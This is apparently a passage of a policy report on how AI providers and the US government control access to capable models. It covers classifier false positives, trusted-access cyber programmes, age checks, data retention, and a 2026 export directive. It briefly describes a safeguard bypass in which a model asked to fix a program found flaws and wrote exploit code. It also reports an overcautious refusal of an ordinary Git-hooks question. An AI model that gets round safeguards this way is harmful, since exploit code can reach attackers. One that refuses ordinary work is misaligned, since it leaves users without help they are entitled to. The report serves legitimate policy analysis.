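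People can't always predict what will trigger a classifier. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Anthropic's programming tool about new configuration options for Git hooks, small programs that run automatically when a programmer saves changes. The tool refused and cited a possible violation of the usage policy. The refusal had some basis, because attackers can hide harmful code in such hooks, but most people who ask about them just want to configure their software.

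Switching models can also make research harder to reproduce. If a biologist repeats an experiment and a classifier redirects the second run to another model, the change of model may alter the results. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) therefore advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and every switch.

### Why most flagged sessions are harmless

A classifier can catch nearly all misuse even when almost all the sessions it flags are harmless. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are harmful, and the classifier flags 95 of them and 5% of sessions overall. Only 95 of the 50,000 flagged sessions would then be harmful. The 5% is the upper limit Anthropic gave for Fable 5, and the other figures are illustrative.

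| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 49,905 | 50,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 949,995 | 950,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 50,000 flagged sessions, or 0.19%, are harmful, because harmful sessions are so rare. Catching all 100 harmful sessions would raise the share only to 0.2%. Flagging 60% fewer sessions while still catching the same 95 would raise it to about 0.5%. For half of the flagged sessions to be harmful, the classifier could flag only 95 harmless sessions, fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

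The provider's response to a flagged session therefore matters a great deal. If each session came from a different person, banning every flagged account would shut out 49,905 honest people to stop 95 others. If the provider instead passes flagged requests to a weaker model, the honest people still get an answer, and many won't notice much difference. The other 95 get less capable help, from a model that has its own safeguards.

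Suppose an honest user loses ten minutes to a needless switch and twenty hours of work and appeals to a needless ban. With switching, honest users lose about 8,300 hours in total, or 88 hours for each harmful session caught. With banning, they lose almost a million hours, or about 10,500 for each harmful session caught. Losing 88 hours is reasonable if the harmful sessions could lead to serious attacks, but losing 10,500 would be hard to justify except for the worst kinds of harm.

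The 5% figure is also an average, and the rate varies widely between people. Someone who uses Fable to write letters may never set off a classifier, while someone who analyses malicious software could do so in most sessions. A weaker model is also of little help to a defender in the middle of an attack. Switching models is a fair way to treat the general public, but it falls hardest on security staff and biologists, whose work gives them the most reason to ask about restricted subjects.

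Repeated flags are stronger evidence than a single one. Suppose a million people have three sessions each, and 100 of them try to do harm every time. If flags were independent, the classifier would flag all three sessions for about 125 honest users and 86 harmful ones. About 41% of the users flagged three times would then be harmful, whereas only 0.19% of individual flagged sessions would come from harmful users. But flags aren't independent, because someone who analyzes malicious software will repeatedly trigger them for the same innocent reason. A provider should therefore have a person review an account with repeated flags before banning it. Checking people's jobs in advance also helps, since a request to attack a test system is much less suspicious when it comes from someone whose employer does this work.

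### What applicants have to prove

Both companies now run trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's began in February 2026 as a pilot for GPT-5.3-Codex. By May it had three levels, and the company published an example of how they differed. When someone asked for a program that exploited a published flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and suggested a tool to check for the vulnerable version. The same model with trusted access wrote the program but refused to use it against a live system, while GPT-5.5-Cyber both wrote it and used it against one.

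OpenAI now calls its tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing and an older programme into the Cyber Verification Program, whose three tiers are Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's help pages set out the conditions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tier | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Much the same |
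| Higher tiers | Authorised test attacks; a further tier for systems such as power grids | Authorised test attacks; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Individuals | Basic tier only | Basic tier only, adults only |
| Strongest model an individual can use with reduced safeguards | Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Sol |
| What an individual needs | Photo ID, a description of the work, a paid plan | Identity check, a hardware security key, a paid plan |
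| Time to a decision | Target of two days for the basic tier and two weeks for Red Team Access | No fixed time |
| After a refusal | Apply again after seven days | Try again if the system offers it |

An independent researcher gets more access from Anthropic than from OpenAI, which keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for everyone below Daybreak Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, although a few have it as an exception.

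The hospital's specialist could get Anthropic's Defense Access, which would let her use the model to confirm that a flaw is real. This would be harder if she worked for a contractor serving ten small hospitals, because approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems and work for customers needs a second application. Her company would also have to show that customers received only finished work and never used the model themselves. OpenAI doesn't let Daybreak members use their access for customers and refers them to a separate partner programme.

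Red Team Access is named after red teams, specialists who attack an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses. A company with its own red team must document its security programme, name the team's leader, confirm that someone authorises each test in advance, and supply evidence of skill, such as professional certificates. A firm that tests other companies can qualify with one strong piece of evidence, such as public credit for discovering a flaw. Otherwise, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent document from a real job. The team can have up to 75 members, and the organisation must confirm that it runs background checks on them.

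These rules seem workable for established firms. They are harder on self-taught people and new companies, though a new company can compensate by getting credit for finding a flaw. Most of the evidence concerns reputation and internal procedures, so a dishonest employee of a respectable firm may go undetected.

Both companies also set requirements for account security, since a criminal who steals an approved account skips the vetting. OpenAI requires individuals to log in with a physical key that nobody can copy. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require even Defense Access members to use login methods that resist phishing, so a fake login page can't capture them. A group had already used Mythos Preview without permission on the day it was announced. According to Cabili, Anthropic traced the breach to an outside supplier's systems. Every approved organisation has its own suppliers and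 employees, so admitting more defenders also creates more places from which access can leak.

Applicants have little recourse when a decision goes against them. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a verification result or explain the checks behind it. After discovering a technical error in its own process, the company removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and apologised. The users had to apply again, with no assurance of regaining access. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants try again after a week with better evidence, and people with banned accounts can fill in an appeal form. It can narrow or withdraw access to the programme at its discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Neither company's rules mention an appeal to anyone outside the company.

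Some secrecy about why an application was rejected is reasonable, because a detailed explanation could help a criminal apply more convincingly next time. But an outside reviewer could examine the reasons without publishing them, as judges sometimes do with confidential evidence. The lack of such a review is a serious problem for a researcher whose income depends on access.

Approval for security work doesn't relax the safeguards on biology. A vaccine researcher has to go through Anthropic's separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which was open only by invitation in September and now takes applications.

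### Checking age

Age checks are meant to prevent some of the harm to minors that followed from long conversations with chatbots. The simplest check is to ask users for their date of birth. This requires them to give up almost no privacy, but any child can get past it by lying. The strictest is to require an ID from everyone. A middle option is to estimate age from how people use the service.

In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users are minors, using signals such as the age of the account, the times of day they use it and the age they gave. Users classified as minors get a version with tighter limits on subjects such as sex, violence and self-harm. Adults can lift the limits by sending a selfie or an ID to Persona, which also checks identities for Anthropic.

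Wrongly flagged users are a smaller share of all those flagged here than in the case of dangerous requests, because minors are much more common than criminals. Suppose that 5% of a million users are under 18, and that the system recognises 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It will restrict 45,000 minors and 47,500 adults, and miss 5,000 minors. About half of the people it restricts will therefore be adults, who have to accept a children's version or submit a picture of their face.

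As with dangerous requests, how sure a provider needs to be about a user's age should depend on the consequences of a mistake. An adult who is wrongly given the teenagers' version of ChatGPT can still use it for most things. Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude and may ban the account, so an adult mistaken for a minor could lose all access to it, including past conversations, until an appeal succeeded.

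An age check doesn't protect children who get around it. If a large provider turns away a 15-year-old, the teenager can use a parent's account or find a companion app that doesn't check ages. A restricted version for teenagers may therefore protect more of them than a ban, provided that this version really is safer.

Much of the loss of privacy is avoidable. A provider that wants to know whether someone is over 18 doesn't need their name or address, and some digital driving licences can confirm a person's age without sharing anything else. Anthropic's identity checks don't accept digital licences. That makes sense if Anthropic has to know exactly who a person is, but an age check wouldn't require that information.

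### What the provider keeps

Many companies that use AI through an API have agreements that the provider will keep none of their conversations. Anthropic overrode these agreements for Fable and Mythos in June. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the company to keep prompts and answers for 30 days, wherever customers get the models. Consumer plans didn't change, because Anthropic already kept those users' conversations.

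Some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance, 300 of them have a 95% chance of at least one success. Software that keeps no records treats each request as an isolated failure, but a month of records makes the pattern obvious. Such records also expose spying or extortion split into many small tasks. An attacker who works over several months can still avoid leaving the whole pattern in any one 30-day period.

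Anthropic doesn't use these records for training. By default its staff can't read them, and a small group of approved reviewers gets access only in cases such as an automatic warning of possible harm. The system logs each time a reviewer looks, and reviewers can't alter the log. The system deletes each conversation after 30 days unless it was flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

The two exceptions matter most to users who have the most to lose from disclosure. Security staff and biologists set off flags more often than others, so Anthropic may keep more of their conversations for longer. Courts can also demand records, and in May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns companies that safety monitoring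 could now come close to letting governments see their data. A foreign ministry, or a law firm whose client is in a dispute with the US government, could reasonably decide not to take that risk.

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the Cyber Verification Program as an exchange in which specialists accept closer surveillance to get the models without their filters. This exchange can override privacy settings that users have already chosen. According to the help page *Cyber Safeguards*, the popular programming tool Cursor turns off its Privacy Mode for any model with reduced security safeguards because Anthropic requires it.

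Anthropic is working on a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control. It wasn't yet generally available when Anthropic described it on the programme's page. If it works, it will remove most of the objection for large companies. A small hospital is less likely to have the staff to set it up. Without it, if the law bars outsiders from keeping patients' data, the hospital's specialist will have to remove that data from every request or use an open-weight model.

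Identity documents are more sensitive than most conversations, because a person can't replace a face or easily change a date of birth. Anthropic leaves the IDs and selfies with Persona, which may use them only to verify users and improve its fraud prevention. Anthropic can look at them when it handles an appeal but doesn't copy them. This keeps the documents apart from the conversations, so a thief would have to break into both companies to learn who asked what. But a company that verifies people for many services is also an attractive target, because it holds so many people's documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' IDs from a contractor that handled appeals over users' ages.

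### Who chooses the defenders

In the two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, organisations privately lobbied the company for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that AI companies have gained a new kind of power in computer security, because defenders' advantage used to come from talent, data and infrastructure but now also depends on which models they may use. Restricted access suits the companies because they can sell a dangerous model while keeping it from the public.

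The companies have good reasons to make these choices themselves. They know their models' weaknesses, hold the records of how people use the models, and can cut off an account within minutes. Somebody also has to decide who gets the restricted version, unless everybody or nobody does. The choice has become less personal, too. Anthropic picked its partners in April, but by November it had published criteria and let an individual researcher apply.

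OpenAI has a conflict of interest. It decides which security firms may use its most permissive models and on what terms, and some of those firms sell products that compete with Daybreak, which OpenAI describes as its own suite of security products. OpenAI says a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval, but one factor it considers is an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large vendor can show this much more easily than a volunteer can, and outsiders can't check how OpenAI weighs it.

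Defenders outside the United States also complain of more limited access. Project Glasswing included organisations abroad, but according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), Mythos 5.1 was open only to some verified American organisations until October. The new programme takes applications from abroad, but Anthropic reviews every application for its highest tier together with the US government. The US government would therefore take part in deciding whether a Brazilian company could use that tier to test a power grid. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. American public bodies got separate access on 30 November, when Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced Mythos 5.2 on a cloud service for the US government.

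Restricting access by country has some justification. An American company can check an American applicant's papers more easily, and it may have no way to act against a dishonest applicant abroad. But attackers look for the weakest target, so if hospitals in poorer countries can't get the tools that American hospitals use, criminals have more reason to attack them. Software flaws that only specialists in those countries would have noticed also remain unfixed for everyone who uses the software.

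Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, sort AI systems into three tiers instead of leaving the decision to developers. Systems for learning would have deliberately limited abilities, and anyone could use them anonymously. Systems for research and development would require registration, with stricter checks for more capable systems. Frontier systems would be available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes, with full records of use.

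The body would judge each system on its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its declared purpose and safety. It would then assign the highest tier indicated by any of these. For autonomy, Toh and Jain suggest a scale from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change how it operates. A system that acts on its own for long periods would be at level 3, which pushes it towards the top tier even if its capability alone would not.

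Toh and Jain propose that an international standards body publish the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet standards. Applicants would then know what to prove, and a company could no longer favour its best customers. The benefit to foreign applicants is less clear. A national institute answers to its own government and might be stricter with them than a company that wants their business, and a standards body would have no power to enforce the criteria.

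The proposal would also shut many people out, because it assigns whole systems to tiers. Claude Fable 5.2 is a frontier model, so it would presumably be in the top tier, and a subscriber who pays $20 a month to use it for programming or translation would lose access. A provider can instead restrict a few subjects and leave the rest of a frontier model open, as Anthropic does with its two versions, though the safeguards could fail.

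Under a more limited reform, companies would continue to check applicants, since they already have the staff and systems, but a public body would write the criteria and hear appeals. This resembles Shevlane's suggestion that governments write the rules for access. The researcher whom OpenAI turned down could then appeal, though the public body would need people who understand security work well enough to recognise a real defender without the usual certificates.

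## Government decisions about who gets a new model

In June 2026 the US government began deciding who could use some new language models. Within two weeks it led Anthropic to switch off two models for all users and persuaded OpenAI to limit one of its models to about 20 customers. No federal law gave any agency general power to approve language models, so officials used export rules written for other technologies and relied on the companies' cooperation.

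A government can act on a release in five main ways. The table describes them as they stood in the United States in 2026.

| Method | Legal basis | Who decides | Evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Agreement with the developer | The developer | Government tests of the model | None needed, because the developer may go ahead anyway |
| Early access for agencies | Executive order of 2 June, voluntary | The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify | A classified test of hacking ability | None in the order |
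| Export rules | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The Commerce Department | Its own finding of risk, which it need not publish | A lawsuit, on narrow grounds |
| Approval of customers | An exemption from export rules (Anthropic) or an informal request (OpenAI) | The Commerce Department or White House offices | Not published | None |
| Licensing, or a power to block | None yet | Depends on the law Congress passes | Depends on the law | Usually a court |

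### Voluntary testing

The mildest method is for the government to test a model and leave the release decision to its developer. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, does this testing. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group under CAISI with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Such experts can test for abilities that a company's own staff may not know enough to look for, such as helping with nuclear weapons.

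In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before and after public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Because the agreements are voluntary, CAISI can't stop a release even if a model does badly in testing.

CAISI is also in a weak position. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out its duties and that its funding is capped at $20 million. Anthropic set aside five times that amount in free usage for Project Glasswing alone.

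### The executive order of 2 June

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the White House worked on a more formal procedure. Axios reported in May that a draft order asked developers to share models at least 90 days before public release. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump postponed the signing because he feared the policy could weaken America's technological lead. Less than two weeks later, he signed a version that limited this early access to 30 days.

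*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to design a framework with three parts. First, a developer can ask whether a model is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. Finally, the developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to protect important computer systems.

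Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than that. News reports often described the 30 days as coming before public release instead.

Thirty days is enough to test a model but not to repair much software. Under the earlier head-start formula, with the same illustrative rates (μ = 2, λ = 0.95), defenders have a 15% chance of finishing first within 30 days and a 35% chance within 90. Even these estimates assume that defenders have the model from the first day, but under the order the government gets it first.

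Under the order, only a model's computer security capabilities determine whether it is covered. A model that made dangerous biological viruses much easier to produce would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking, although the case for restricting access is stronger in biology than in computer security.

One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of models. The clause doesn't take away any power that agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

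### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* drew on a copy of the letter that Bloomberg had obtained.

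The order also applied to foreign nationals in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American hospitals and banks.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood that someone had got around Fable's safeguards by asking it to read a particular program and fix the flaws. It objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models.

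Anthropic later examined the report by Amazon's researchers that had prompted the order. The bypass had led Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

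Anthropic was judging evidence against its own product, but anyone with the report could repeat the test on models already on sale. If the finding is right, this bypass added almost no risk. Officials may have worried more that others might follow, since this one was found within days and Fable 5 was safe to release only if its safeguards worked. That was a good reason to investigate quickly, but it doesn't explain why the order included Mythos 5, which lacked many of those safeguards by design and was open only to vetted partners.

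The government had also helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic said that officials, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff together spent thousands of hours on testing. A review before release can therefore miss a problem that the same government considers serious enough for a recall three days later.

### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for selected users of Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) reports that the exemption covered a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. In his letter, Lutnick said that the department had assessed the "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would reach the wrong people. He also noted Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return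 of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

A second letter on 30 June ended the requirement for both models, 18 days after it began (Cyber Security News quotes the letter). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

| Model | Restriction began | First users afterwards | Public access | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | Listed US organisations, 26 June | None planned | Further partners to follow in coordination with the government |
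| Fable 5 | 12 June | The public | 1 July | A stricter filter; extra charges for subscribers after 7 July |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | About 20 partners | 9 July | Further government tests before the public launch |

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so programmers lost some legitimate use of Fable for protection against something Anthropic says weaker models could already do. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

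Anthropic also promised to give agencies earlier access to important models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a common standard for the industry. Some of this continued earlier work. But Anthropic was negotiating while its most valuable product was off the market, so these promises were less voluntary than the order of 2 June intended such cooperation to be.

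Anthropic also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging a bypass. It has four criteria: how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it permits, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the last, because asking a model to fix a program is an ordinary request. The scale could give governments a published basis for acting if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

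### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to privately tell one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often sent such notices to companies that sell chip technology to China, but it had never sent one this broad.

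Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. The department treated a model's answer to a foreign national's prompt as a release of the model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat access to a model as an export, because a user sees the model's answers but never its weights or code. In 2016 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release of it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, exclude remote use of software from export control. Companies have relied on these opinions for years. A bill in Congress,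 the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have it.

The department's best reply is probably that distillation lets foreign companies obtain some of the technology through access alone. But in a similar case under export rules, giving a foreign national in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs isn't a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the readable source code from it.

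The letter also cited a regulation on military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign national, including Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide restriction on that worry.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other companies' models by the same standard, and who would decide when access could resume. They also asked whether it had followed the consultation process the law prescribes for controls on emerging technology. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no review by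 other agencies and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agencies, so a challenger can't simply argue that a decision was unreasonable. The department withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. A company that suddenly loses its main product needs a court decision within days, but ordinary lawsuits rarely move that fast.

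Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead have published a control in a temporary category for newly restricted technologies, with technical limits that applied to every developer. Companies would then have known in advance which models were affected.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without being ordered to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and had not expected such a strict limit.

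OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the first users as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". In a memo to staff quoted by Quartz (2026), Sam Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo describes a government veto over customers, whereas the public wording suggests that OpenAI only told officials whom it had chosen.

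OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, security defenders and partners abroad. The company accepted it because it thought this was the quickest way to a public launch.

The preview limited access to the cheap Terra and Luna models as well as Sol, the flagship. OpenAI rated even Sol below the Critical level for computer security. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws but did not build a complete working attack by itself. But on another test of exploiting flaws, it performed about as well as Mythos Preview while using about a third of the output tokens. Officials who thought Mythos dangerous therefore had some reason to be careful with Sol, but much less reason to be careful with Luna.

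CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company launched all three models publicly on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to launch, but a White House official said, "No such permission is required or granted," and added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

This was legally correct. But OpenAI had just seen the government take its main competitor's best model off the market within hours, and it had good reason to expect serious consequences if it ignored the request. It also could not appeal, because there was formally no decision to appeal.

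### How the review works now

The White House announced at the start of August that the voluntary framework was complete but decided not to publish it. Officials showed it to selected companies at a meeting on 4 August but did not let them copy or photograph it. Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about the meeting.

Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Officials encouraged companies to submit models for review when they are nearly ready for release. During the review, which involves officials from several agencies, developers have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does.

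In September, companies still did not know exactly how to start the process or who would examine their models. One person told Axios that the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies they would know one when they made it. The framework also had no procedure for publicly reporting incidents before a model's release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

CAISI's role in these decisions is uncertain. The June order doesn't name it, but does list the director of NIST, its parent body, among the people the agencies must consult. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that officials had told CAISI to take down the announcement of its new testing agreements while the White House was working on the order. CAISI still did the tests when the government needed to know whether Fable's safeguards or GPT-5.6 were good enough. Its director, Chris Fall, has since left, and NIST's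 director took over as acting head, according to CyberScoop.

Later models reached the public without an order like the one in June. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before announcing it on 21 July. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August, as its own safety framework required, it voluntarily informed the administration, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that Altman called the government review that followed a "productive process". Astra then went from selected organisations to paying subscribers in one day, so the trusted-partner stage can be very short.

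Anthropic and OpenAI released newer flagships, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public in November. The order doesn't require anyone to announce which models the NSA has designated or what the reviewers found, so the public learns of a review only if a company or an official mentions it.

### Whether governments should review models first

Security agencies know things that developers don't. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign government already has a similar model, in which case withholding an American one achieves little, or that a hostile group is looking for the ability the model would provide. It may also know which power companies have left a serious flaw unrepaired. In Commey's terms, the agency has a better idea than developers do of how soon attackers will find a substitute.

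Companies also have a financial reason to release early, while the harm from an attack falls mostly on other people. An agency doesn't lose sales when it recommends two more weeks of testing.

The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so it benefits from early access to a model that finds unknown flaws, whether or not the review makes the public safer. The order provides for restrictions on how agencies use the models, but the public can't see them.

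Critics object most often to the secrecy. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". McGuire objected to using "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its test, developers could train models to do badly on it, and the questions might reveal which attacks the agency knows about. But neither risk arises from publishing the rules on who may apply, how long a review takes or how the government chooses trusted partners.

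The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that research centres funded by the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The agencies would still make the final decision. Because these centres don't depend on AI companies for money, they could catch technical mistakes without favouring a developer, but their Defense Department funding would make them a weaker check on political pressure.

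Anthropic's case quickly raised suspicions of political favouritism. The Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling it out. GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, yet OpenAI received no such letter, which supports this view. But the administration restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks later and lifted the order against Anthropic within three weeks. The known facts fit either favouritism or improvisation, and the department could have eased much of the suspicion by publishing its reasons.

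The June directive also cut off allies, applying the same restrictions to a British hospital as to a Russian intelligence service. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew whether friendly governments could become trusted partners. Excluding foreign organisations makes them easier targets and puts American companies that share their suppliers or software at greater risk.

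Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the framework, and that small and open-source developers feared rules that would favour large companies with closed models. A small company may not be able to send its best engineers to Washington for weeks, as OpenAI did. For now, small developers with less advanced systems will probably avoid review. But they would be worse off if business customers began to treat government review as a mark of quality that only large companies could obtain.

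Open-weight models are exempt, and the framework reportedly states that it does not restrict them once they are public. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering whether to include them. The government could ask American developers to submit such models before publication, but Chinese developers have little reason to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy called the framework the wrong tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

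A delay of two or three weeks gives open-weight models little direct advantage, since they are months behind the best closed models. Unpredictable government decisions may help them more. A Canadian company that lost access to Fable without notice has good reason to keep a downloaded model ready, because no government can switch it off.

### Bills before Congress

Licensing and a power to block differ mainly in who has the burden of proof. A developer must show that its model is safe enough before it gets a licence, whereas a government with a power to block must show that the model is dangerous. This difference matters a great deal when the evidence is as uncertain as it was in most of the uplift trials, because whoever has the burden of proof will often fail to meet it.

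In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require model evaluators to be licensed. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

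A court hearing in June would have let Anthropic see the evidence and answer it before losing its product. Given the facts that later became public, the government would almost certainly have lost. But the proposed standard is so strict that it might also protect a dangerous model. Whether a catastrophe is imminent depends on how people will use the model, which nobody knows before release. The government might have to wait until an attack was already being prepared, which would be too late if the model's weights were public.

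Other proposals are more modest. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise CAISI's funding to the $20 million ceiling. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) provides for a possible study of whether CAISI should become an agency and what further authority it needs. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft that would create federal AI rules and temporarily override certain state laws. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

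## Outside scrutiny of models in public use

Anyone with a free account can test a hosted model and publish the results without asking the company's permission. Much of the independent evidence about language models, including the British trial of medical advice and the rankings by Artificial Analysis, comes from people who did this.

Low prices make fairly large tests affordable. Suppose a model refuses 10% of a fixed set of borderline requests, and a researcher wants to detect a rise to 15%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the researcher would need about 680 requests per round for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If each request uses 300 tokens of input and 200 of output, a round costs about 9 cents with GPT-6 Luna and $7 with Claude Fable 5.2, so a university group could run one every day.

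Testing an agent costs far more. A task on the Artificial Analysis index costs an average of $26.54 with Fable 5.2, so a thousand runs would cost about $26,500. As the best models become more expensive to run, outsiders increasingly need a large grant or free credits from the company whose model they are testing. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has received access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

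### What a public account leaves out

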